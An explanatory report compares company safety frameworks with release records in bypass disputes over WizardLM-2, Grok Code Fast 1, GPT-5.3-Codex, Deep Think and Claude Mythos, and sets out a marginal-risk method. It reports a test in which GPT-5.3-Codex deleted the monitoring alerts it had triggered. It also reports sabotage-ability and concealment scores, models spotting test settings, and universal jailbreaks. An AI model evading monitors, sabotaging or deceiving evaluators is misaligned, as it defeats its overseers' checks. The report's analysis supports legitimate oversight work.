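# Bypassed Safety Processes and the Risk of a Released AI Model: Which Matters More

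## What the dispute is about

Companies that develop advanced AI models usually say in advance how they will test a new model, who must approve it and what protections it needs before the public can use it. Those steps, along with anything the company has promised to do or publish after release, make up its safety process. Sometimes a company releases a model after skipping a required step, cutting it short, overruling its result or explaining the requirement away. This report calls any of these a bypass. People who follow AI safety disagree about how much a bypass matters compared with the danger of the model itself. Some consider the broken rule more serious even if the model turns out to be harmless. Others focus on the danger and consider most breaches paperwork problems.

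A clear example comes from mid-April 2024, when researchers at Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing-based group, published a language model called WizardLM-2 with open weights, so anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. An employee told The Information that Microsoft's policies required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication, after testing whether it could do such things as write violent or disturbing content (quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, 2024). The WizardLM team had not done the required toxicity test, a check for abusive or offensive output. In an apology that Android Authority reproduced, the team explained that it had not released a model for months and was "unfamiliar with the new release process". Microsoft deleted the model within hours. By then, according to 404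 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded it and put copies back on GitHub and Hugging Face, so it could no longer be recalled.

WizardLM-2's release clearly bypassed a safety process, but there is little evidence that the model was dangerous. OctoAI, a company that had rushed to host WizardLM-2 for its customers, asked the testing firm Vijil to run about 9,900 provocative prompts through it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports a score of 98.33, where higher is better. Mixtral-8x22B, the already public model that Microsoft's researchers had fine-tuned to make WizardLM-2, scored 89.46. Mixtral-8x22B is easy to beat because it had not been trained to be polite, but WizardLM-2 also did about as well on nearly every type of prompt as an older public model tuned to follow instructions. It did slightly worse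 on a set of 50 prompts built as deliberate attacks, failing 4% while the other two models failed none. OctoAI had a commercial reason to welcome these results, and the tests covered only toxicity, so they don't show whether the model could help with weapons or hacking.

### The steps of a safety process

The test that the WizardLM team missed was one item in a company's internal rules. For the most severe risks, developers now publish a longer sequence of steps, called a safety framework. The first appeared in September 2023. In May 2024, a month after Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write one, and four more joined later. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. The number of companies with a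 framework more than doubled that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). These frameworks remain mostly voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve frameworks. They differ a good deal, but their processes typically follow roughly the same order.

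The safety process starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. In the biological case, the developer might imagine a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known pathogen and gets stuck on the laboratory work. Capability tests then measure how far the model would get that person. Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, included trials of how much it helped novices and a check of how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Capability here means what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw it out, so a test done with little effort can miss it. Seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

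The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could have done with the tools of 2021. Nine of the twelve frameworks have such thresholds. A model that crosses one needs safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filters that catch dangerous questions and answers, limits on who gets access, and security against theft of the weights. All twelve companies provide for some safeguards for deployed models. Nine also set conditions for stopping a deployment, and eight set conditions for stopping development.

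People then review the evidence, and someone with the authority to do so decides whether to release the model. The developer also publishes a system card, which reports the tests and the safety decisions it based on them. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. The system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models reported that the group had examined the test results and found that neither model reached a High threshold (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, has a section on how the company decided to release the model. The card gives the level of safeguards chosen and reports some unwelcome findings, including an increase in the model's ability to conceal sabotage that Anthropic judged too small to change the decision.

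A developer can fail to comply at any of these points, and the requirements also change. Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that some of what the company had presented as its own commitments became recommendations for the whole industry. Anyone alleging a breach has to check which version applied at the time.

Safety steps also differ in the harms they are meant to catch, and "Company skipped safety test" would be an accurate headline whether the test was for catastrophic harm or offensive output. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reserves the term "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Microsoft's framework, which came after the WizardLM-2 episode, covers mass-casualty weapons, offensive hacking and advanced autonomy. The toxicity prompts in OctoAI's comparison, by contrast,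 were designed to provoke insults, profanity, threats and sexual content.

### Capability and release risk

Release risk is the chance and size of the serious harm that a released model adds. It depends on the model's capabilities, on its safeguards and on who can use it, so a very capable model can be fairly safe to release, even after its developer announces that it has crossed a capability threshold. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as levels at which models may pose heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", so crossing one indicates what the model might do without safeguards.

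In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies added security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. These measures did not change the models' abilities but did make the releases less risky, though it is hard to say by how much. In the same update, they report that skilled attackers who get ten attempts can still get past safeguards about half the time. Open weights increase the risk, because the developer loses control of the model once people have downloaded it. Researchers have tried to make such models "unlearn" harmful knowledge, but others have reversed the effect by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Two models of equal ability can therefore carry very different release risks if one is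 available only through a company's filters and the other can be downloaded.

Unlike WizardLM-2, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was a powerful model. OpenAI released it on 5 March 2026 alongside GPT-5.4 Thinking, with a system card that covered only the Thinking version. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author judged that Pro was probably the best model in the world at the time for biological research and for orchestrating cyberattacks. They found no published safety tests of it. They thought it "highly unlikely" to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI applies its filters for weapons-related requests to any model it hosts, but they still called the missing tests "a bad precedent".

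A reader weakened their complaint by pointing out that Pro is probably the Thinking model run with extra computation, and that OpenAI had handled such versions in the same way since at least o3-pro in 2025. Mahajan and the co-author added a correction but kept their recommendations, partly because OpenAI had earlier run separate biology tests on the Pro version of GPT-5. The company had reasoned that extra computation can raise scores and that the underlying model was already near the High threshold.

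### Four questions in one

Mahajan and the co-author could call the release safe and the precedent bad without contradicting themselves, because the two judgments are answers to different questions. The question of whether the process or the model "matters more" combines at least four separate questions.

1. How much harm may this release add? This is a question about one model, in the form in which people can get it. For WizardLM-2 the answer is probably very little. The model it came from was already public, and the fine-tuned version was, if anything, less offensive.

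2. What does the breach predict about the developer's later releases? The WizardLM-2 episode showed that a research team at one of the world's largest companies could publish a model without knowing the current rules, and that nothing physically stopped them. The next model to slip through might be a worse one. Or Microsoft might have fixed the gap in a week, in which case the breach predicts almost nothing.

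3. Did the developer do wrong? That turns on what it had promised, what it knew and why it acted as it did. The WizardLM team forgot a step and admitted it within a day or so. An executive who overrules a failed test to meet a launch date has behaved much worse, even if both models prove equally harmless.

4. What response is due? Microsoft pulled the model, and by then this achieved little. A technical lock that kept researchers from uploading anything without the board's approval would have done more. Elsewhere the right response might be a published explanation, an outside audit, a fine or nothing at all.

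The answers to these questions can point in different directions. A developer might follow every step of a weak framework and still release a dangerous model, so the answer to the first question would be bad even though there was no breach to discuss under the others. The first two questions both concern future harm, so in principle one can weigh a small added risk now against a somewhat higher chance of a careless release later, when models can do more. Whether the developer did wrong can't be weighed in the same way, because it is not an amount of harm. Someone who insists that the broken promise matters more and someone who insists that the model is harmless may both be right, and may not notice at first that they are answering different questions.

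### The two positions

The case for putting the process first concerns more than the model being released. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy lead, made this argument when the company released o3-pro without a system card of its own. In a comment that Mahajan and the co-author later quoted, Brundage wrote that the term "system card" exists because the model is not the only thing that matters, and that "lax processes/corner-cutting/groupthink get more dangerous each day". Brundage thought that if OpenAI had decided a full assessment was a poor use of time, it should have said so, but did not demand that it repeat every test. The argument is that a developer's habits carry over from one model to the next while the models grow more capable, so a shortcut that does no harm this year will do serious harm in some later year, and nobody will know beforehand which year that is. Outsiders also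 have little besides the process by which to judge a company's claim that a model is safe, so skipping part of it weakens that assurance. Even when developers do run the tests, dangerous abilities may go unnoticed, because models increasingly tell test settings from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. Brundage also worried about who bears the burden of proof. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports Brundage's criticism of an OpenAI post that seemed to favour releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. On this view, a company that waives its own checks whenever a model looks harmless is already following that policy.

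The opposing case is that harm comes from what models do, and that the details of a company's framework have little bearing on it. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, documents a breach but gives it little weight. Anthropic's framework required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a much more capable model. It gave a group of partner companies its Claude Mythos Preview model weeks before that discussion appeared, and the post's author concluded that it had probably broken the rule. The author nevertheless called the exercise nitpicking over details that "I don't think matter much for x-risk", meaning risks to humanity's survival. The author rejects the assumptions behind the frameworks, and so thinks that following them would not make anyone much safer. Other work gives some support to a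 low opinion of the frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other industries, and the scores ran from 8% to 35%. Some rules may even do damage. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote of old requirements that were "distorting our safety efforts". People who hold this view would rather ask about a release's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to what people could already do. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls that approach generally sensible. If the marginal risk is close to zero, publishing a document late makes no difference to safety. The LessWrong post allows one exception, which is that the missed requirement would matter if it revealed "an organizational inability to create and follow a checklist",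 because the checklist might one day require Anthropic to halt.

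## Establishing whether a safety process was bypassed

An accusation that a company broke its safety rules usually comes from comparing the company's safety framework with its system card for a new model. This comparison is difficult because companies revise their frameworks, leave important terms undefined and hold most of the evidence about what they did before a release. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body settles these disputes before a model ships. Journalists, watchdog groups and people on forums do the work instead, and they can still establish a lot from public documents.

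### Checking an allegation

1. Find the version of the rule that was in force on the release date. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a fuller one that August. The Frontier AI Framework that xAI (2025) published on 31 December came later still, so it is no guide to whether a model released in August complied. It helps to save copies. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post from the watchdog blog AI Lab Watch, records that xAI removed a mention of testing by the UK AI Security Institute from a model card without announcing the change or updating the date on the card.

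2. Quote the trigger and the required step. The trigger is the condition that brings the rule into play, and the step is what the developer must then do. Copy out both word for word, along with any clause that allows exceptions, because press summaries tend to make rules sound firmer than they are. Three of the four disputes below are mainly about the trigger.

3. Establish what the developer did, and when. Testing a model, deciding to release it and publishing the results are separate acts, often with separate dates. A missing document doesn't prove that a test was missing. "Release" can also mean several things, since a company may use a model internally for weeks, then give it to a few partners, and only later offer it to everyone.

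4. Obtain the developer's answer. Sometimes a spokesperson gives it to a reporter, and sometimes it is already in the system card, a long way from the summary. Check whether the developer disputes the facts or only the meaning of the rule.

5. Classify the departure, and state how certain the classification is. "Probably a breach, on the more natural reading" is a perfectly good result.

### Kinds of departure

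Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Gallagher sorts recent cases into three classes: evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them. The article explains these by example, but they differ roughly as follows. A company evades a rule when it interprets the rule so that it doesn't apply, usually by reading its trigger narrowly. It ignores a rule when it goes ahead even though the trigger is plainly met. It changes a rule when it rewrites the framework to allow something it used to forbid.

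Gallagher's example of a changed rule is Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which dropped a commitment to pause development. A company that changes a rule openly and then follows the new version hasn't bypassed anything, even if the new version is worse. But if the company changes the rule after a release, or in the same document that announces the release, the old rule still applied when it decided to release the model, and the change is part of its defence.

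These three classes suggest that the company knew what it was doing, so they need two additions. The first is the honest mistake. WizardLM-2 is the obvious example, and the explanation is believable because the team admitted the error quickly and gained little from it. The second is the documented exception, in which a company acknowledges that a rule applies, departs from it, and records who approved this and why, no later than the release. This isn't a bypass if the framework allows exceptions and the company meets the conditions. If the framework doesn't allow them, the company has still bypassed its process, but openly, so outsiders can judge its reasons. Miles Brundage wanted something close to this from OpenAI over o3-pro.

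The class should depend on what the company knew and what it wrote down, not on how bad the outcome was. The harm a released model causes doesn't show whether the company released it by mistake or in a deliberate breach.

### xAI's Grok Code Fast 1

In the clearest of the four cases, xAI set a numerical criterion for deployment. Its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025 required "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025). MASK is a public test that asks a model the same thing twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to lie. In an item that AI Lab Watch reproduced, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. xAI counted a response as dishonest when the model had a consistent belief and explicitly contradicted it.

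About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK. xAI tested the final version of the model, so it can't attribute the score to an earlier draft, and the score is too far above 50% for rounding to explain the difference.

xAI's answer is in the same card. It acknowledged that the rate was higher than that of its larger Grok 4 model and suggested that safety training might be partly responsible, because the training taught the model to answer any query that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. It also wrote that the model was for coding and that it did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". Elsewhere in the card it judged the overall risk low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 at tasks relevant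 to weapons and hacking. Gallagher summarises this as an argument that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. That is more than xAI wrote. It argued that the score wasn't worrying and never mentioned the threshold.

AI Lab Watch's post argues that the limit applied "full stop", whatever the model's abilities or intended use. But xAI had a better defence in the framework's section on deployment decisions, which allowed that the expected benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh "the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A coding model sold mainly to developers might be such a release. To use this clause properly, though, xAI would have had to admit that the model had failed the criterion and explain which benefits outweighed the failure. The card contains no such comparison, so xAI ignored the rule without claiming the exception available to it. When The Information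 reported the breach about a month later, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, complained that xAI was "trying to do so quietly".

Under a second limit in the framework, xAI was supposed to keep the model's answer rate below 1 in 20 on an internal set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. AI Lab Watch noticed that xAI never reported whether it had met this limit. The card reports that the model answered none of the harmful requests in a more general refusal test, but that test used a different set of questions. People outside xAI can suspect a breach, but they can't establish one without the answer rate on the restricted questions.

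The honesty limit was never likely to protect anyone, even though a company could clearly break it. Stein-Perlman harshly criticized it in a blog post, partly because MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, and a model with secret goals could do well on the test. xAI also ran MASK without the software that lets the model act on a user's files, though most customers would use the model with it.

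### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for long programming tasks, on 5 February 2026. The rule in force was version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had last updated in April 2025. The trigger was a High rating for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

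Reaching High triggers safeguards against misuse by customers, and nobody disputes that OpenAI added those. The dispute is about further safeguards against misalignment when a company uses the model widely in its own work. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026) describes these as meant to catch a model that acts deceptively, hides its abilities or otherwise works against its developers.

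It isn't certain that the model was High. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, couldn't rule this out, and was treating the model as High as a precaution. The difference doesn't help OpenAI much, because it announced that it was "activating the associated safeguards" and so had accepted that a precautionary rating triggers the rule.

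OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, set up automated monitoring of users' prompts and the model's answers, and added identity checks for people who often used the model's riskier abilities. A monitoring system also reviewed its own staff's use of the model after the fact. OpenAI conceded that this system did not prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it justifies its protections. There is therefore little dispute about the facts, and the case depends on whether the framework required more.

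OpenAI responded in a note near the end of the system card. It had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any internal use of a High cybersecurity model required the extra safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the model had completed the company's full testing process and had not shown such autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the lack of autonomy. OpenAI was also confident that it had complied with California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

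The Midas Project rejected this, and so did several people who had read the framework closely. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's earlier post about version 2, lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, then adds "probably". If the hedge was about the wording, it is slight evidence that the text wasn't completely clear. But the post's first interpretation was the one OpenAI now says is mistaken.

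If the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI bypassed its process, because by its own account its internal monitoring did not meet the standard. Under OpenAI's reading, whether it bypassed the process depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this and had to rely on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show the ability was absent, since an earlier and weaker model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had treated cybersecurity as High because it could not rule the ability out, but it did not take the same approach to autonomy.

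Outside tests gave mixed evidence. *Model Evaluation*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of tasks in network security, 72% in finding and exploiting software flaws, and 53% in evading detection. It completed none of a harder set of multi-stage attacks. It often found a plausible way in, but then failed to keep its reasoning coherent across the stages or to adapt when an early assumption turned out wrong. Irregular judged it broadly similar to the GPT-5.2 models, which OpenAI hadn't rated High. These results fit OpenAI's claim that the model couldn't work independently for long.

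Other testers, whose results OpenAI included in the system card, saw more reason for concern. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours and still produced new results after processing 50 million or more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage ability, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo had instructed the model to commit sabotage in short, simulated tasks, so the score doesn't measure its inclination to do so. The model rarely acted covertly in Apollo's other tests. But Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments that rely on a model being unable to do harm, and OpenAI relied partly on such an argument to justify leaving out the extra safeguards.

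This looks like evasion in the Midas Project's sense, and it was more likely than not a bypass. The meaning OpenAI said it intended is a sensible view of the risk, since a model that can hack but can't plan for long is less likely to escape its developer's control. But OpenAI clarified the rule on the day it needed the clarification. If it had published the narrower rule a month earlier, critics could have attacked the rule, but they would have had a much weaker claim that OpenAI broke it. The dispute did not end in February. In July 2026, Fortune reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

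### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, a week after OpenAI's release, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model does extra reasoning before answering. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google published no safety results with the update.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework applied, since the version list on the company's *Frontier safety* page shows that the next version didn't appear until April. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires a risk assessment when a new frontier model first goes to outside users. Later versions of the model need a further assessment if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but Google need not repeat steps where an earlier assessment is still appropriate.

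The trigger seems to have been met. The framework lists reasoning among the abilities that Google measures when deciding whether a new assessment is necessary, so a puzzle score is relevant even if it has little to do with weapons or hacking. The framework's stated reason for the rule is that a material change in a model's abilities may undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks.

Google's answer changed as people asked about it. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro and was covered by that model's tests. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out "additional safety evaluations" and said these confirmed the model was safe to launch. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a 2026 review, Google's corrected position was that the framework did not strictly require new tests,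 but that Google had done some and would share them soon.

Google undermined its claim about the older model a week after the update, when it launched Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its *Gemini 3.1 Pro* announcement, Google called the model "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible", referring to the new Deep Think's breakthroughs. Subscribers had apparently been using an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Google may have had some basis for its first answer, since it describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro, but that answer would have misled readers.

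Before it came out that Deep Think's underlying model had changed, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, offered a more interesting defence of Google. Brown argued that if Deep Think was only the old model with more computation, releasing it changed little, because anyone willing to build the surrounding software and pay for the computation could already get similar results. Brown thought developers should measure in advance what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computation per question. The review's author replied that working out how to use that much computation well is a large part of the difficulty, so a product that does it for people adds something and needs its own tests. Brown's argument is a good one about how to write the rules, but it does not fit this case, given that change in the model.

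The safety results that eventually appeared were fairly reassuring. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports a full evaluation, focused on Deep Think mode, in which the model reached none of the framework's critical capability levels. The model did pass an early-warning level for hacking, as Gemini 3 Pro had. Deep Think did considerably worse at hacking tasks than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the cost of the extra computation. For details of the tests and protections, the card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which is about the earlier model.

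The card doesn't give the date of the evaluation. If Google finished it before 12 February, it may have done the assessment its framework required and only been late in reporting it. If it finished afterwards, it released the model before completing the assessment. Google's statement that the tests confirmed the model was "safe to launch" suggests the earlier date but doesn't establish it. The Midas Project classes the case as evasion, which fairly describes Google's argument that such a large jump in performance required nothing new, but it hasn't been proven that Google skipped a test.

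### Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview

The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview concerns a "risk discussion", a document describing how a new model changed Anthropic's earlier analysis of risk. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* explains that version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had two triggers for publishing one. The first was to "publicly deploy" a model that Anthropic judged significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. Anthropic also had to publish one within 30 days if it determined that a model used only inside the company posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

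Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, then gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft. On 7 April it announced the model and published the system card and the risk discussion. It reported that it had extended access to more than 40 other organisations, and that many of the launch partners had already been using Mythos "for several weeks". If the partners' access counted as public deployment, the risk discussion was weeks late.

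A commenter on the post, who does not work at Anthropic, argued that the launch partners' earlier access was not "public deployment", which naturally means that members of the general public can use the model. On this reading, Anthropic had no duty to publish even on 7 April, so it can't have been late. But Anthropic itself seems to have thought that the April release met the condition, though that release was also limited to selected organisations. When it explained its decisions under the policy in its system card, it quoted the publication requirement, wrote that it "must" publish when it releases a significantly more capable model, and stated that Mythos was one. The post's author could find no principled definition under which the 40 later organisations were public and the launch partners were not.

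The commenter replied that Anthropic might have copied the paragraph from an earlier card, or drafted it when it still planned a general release, without noticing what it implied. This is believable, and it would mean that Anthropic had followed its rule but described its compliance carelessly. Another commenter was tired of such explanations and complained that Anthropic tends to imply a commitment and then retreat to a narrower version when people object.

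It is less clear whether Anthropic broke the 30-day rule. The clock starts when Anthropic "determines" that an internal model is covered, and the policy set no deadline for doing so. If Anthropic made that determination on 24 February, the discussion was due on 25 March. If it did so after 8 March, or never, publication on 7 April was in time. Anthropic assessed the risk from Mythos acting against its developers' intentions as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and people can reasonably disagree about whether that amounts to a significant additional risk. The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, and its answer was that there was a strong case that the rule applied. The author was less convinced and called the question "iffy".

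On 2 April, five days before the announcement, Anthropic published version 3.1 of the rule, which reworded the comparison for internal models in a way that might have excluded Mythos. But the partners had received access under version 3.0, so the later rewording couldn't excuse a failure to publish when they got access.

I would not class this case with xAI's. Anthropic probably missed its deadline for external release, as the author concluded, but "public" is undefined and its ordinary meaning favours the company. The documents also contain no sign that anyone chose to delay the discussion. An honest mistake, or a rule that nobody had thought through for a limited release, explains the facts about as well as evasion does.

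### Reversed decisions

A company may approve a release and then withdraw it, hold a model back and release it later, or change its view of whether a threshold has been reached. Such a reversal isn't a bypass in itself, because new evidence should be able to change a decision. The worry is that the company changed course because of a launch date, a competitor or bad publicity, and came up with its reasons afterwards. It helps to check whether the company recorded its reasons when it changed course and whether the evidence had changed.

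OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings do fairly well by this standard. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership had concluded that earlier models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short of High. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it listed the evidence. The new model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. Its success rate in simulated attacks on computer networks rose from 53% to 80%, and in one attack it found a key in a log file, used it to enter the security monitoring system and deleted the alerts it had set off. On another test the success rate rose only from 87% to 90%, and on the third there was no gain. Someone who shares Irregular's view that the models were much alike can use these figures to argue that OpenAI was too cautious.

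The same card records a decision to go ahead despite bad results. Testers who spent 1,375 hours attacking one of the model's safeguards found six complete universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past the safeguard on many different requests. OpenAI wrote that these were "not blocking" because of the type of jailbreak and the other protections in place, and promised to fix them. The UK AI Security Institute separately developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. Some readers may find OpenAI's reasons weak, but it gave them alongside the failure. Google handled Deep Think worse. It first relied on old tests and then cited new ones without dating them, so outsiders can't tell whether the new tests informed the launch decision or were run after the criticism.

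The same questions should be asked when a developer reverses a decision in favour of caution. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This was not a bypass, because holding a model back doesn't expose the public to it, but it can matter for the next release. If OpenAI cancelled the release because of a safety finding, it in effect set a condition for the successor, which should face the same test before release. If it cancelled for commercial reasons or because the model's performance was disappointing, it set no such condition.

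OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but the release alone doesn't show that OpenAI had dealt with whatever stopped GPT-6.1. Good results on general safety tests wouldn't show it either, because a model can do well on most tests and still have the same fault. The evidence needed is OpenAI's reason for the September decision and, if the reason was a safety finding, results for both models on the same test.

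## Estimating the risk the released model adds

We can establish that xAI broke its honesty rule without knowing whether Grok Code Fast 1 could hurt anyone, so the risk needs a separate estimate. That risk depends on what the model can do, who could use it to cause harm, how much of that harm the safeguards prevent, what those people could already do without the model, and whether the developer can withdraw the release.

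### Capability, users and safeguards

A capability test should measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, because refusals protect the public only while they work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which scientists with PhDs wrote out laboratory procedures they had used themselves, added mistakes, and asked the model what had gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, answered 48% of the 156 questions correctly, or 63% after an adjustment for the questions it refused. The 80th-percentile score among twelve human experts was 36%. The risk estimate should start from the model's adjusted score of 63%.

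The same capability helps some people more than others. A state weapons laboratory might gain little from a model that would greatly help a novice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might misuse a model into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks. Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it fully and build software around it. The top tier consists of groups with the money, data and expertise of an AI developer. People in one tier can also help those in another, as when a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result for ordinary users to download.

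How well safeguards work depends on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model runs on machines the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Skilled attackers still get past many of these controls, and some companies let customers retrain hosted models, which can override the safety training. But the developer can repair the defences after an attack, and the attacker then has to start again.

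When a model's weights are open, only the protections inside the model remain, and these are weak. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a few harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. An attacker doesn't need to collect the examples, because the model can write them. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data works better, because nobody can reactivate what a model never learned, but a user can still supply the missing information. The estimate for an open-weight model should therefore be based on what a well-equipped group could get out of the model after tampering with it. Tse and colleagues conclude that capability thresholds may need to be lower for these models than for hosted ones.

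### Marginal risk

A capable model with poor safeguards may still add little harm if the same people could already do the same things. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give a method for estimating this marginal risk, which they limit to deliberate misuse. They were writing about open weights, but the method works for hosted models too. It has six steps:

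1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the same tools to find the flaws first. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open models let people without any skill make them of a specific person, sometimes on a phone, and there had already been real victims. Kapoor and colleagues also checked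 seven earlier studies of misuse against the method's six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but none could show by itself that open models had increased the risk.

The low rating for software flaws is now out of date. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The baseline has also risen, so a second hosted model of equal strength and equal safeguards would add less risk than Astra did.

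When the baseline moves with each release, small additions can build up to a large risk. If each of ten releases adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own addition small, yet the total risk rises to about 2.6 times its starting level. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Kapoor and colleagues concede other limits of their method, which covers only threats that someone has thought of and doesn't weigh the risk of a release against its benefits.

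### Whether the release can be undone

A developer can withdraw a hosted model in an afternoon, though this doesn't undo harm that has already happened. It can't recall open weights, as Microsoft found with WizardLM-2. Because a developer can always publish the weights later, it makes sense to host the model first. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, says it had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Other developers could copy this sequence.

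### A worked estimate

These considerations can go into a rough calculation of expected harm, which is the average harm one would expect over many similar releases:

expected added harm per year = groups that try × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success × damage per success

The added chance of success is a group's chance with the model minus its chance without it, so this term accounts for marginal risk. As an example with invented figures, suppose a company hosts a model that criminals might use to break into hospital networks.

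| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
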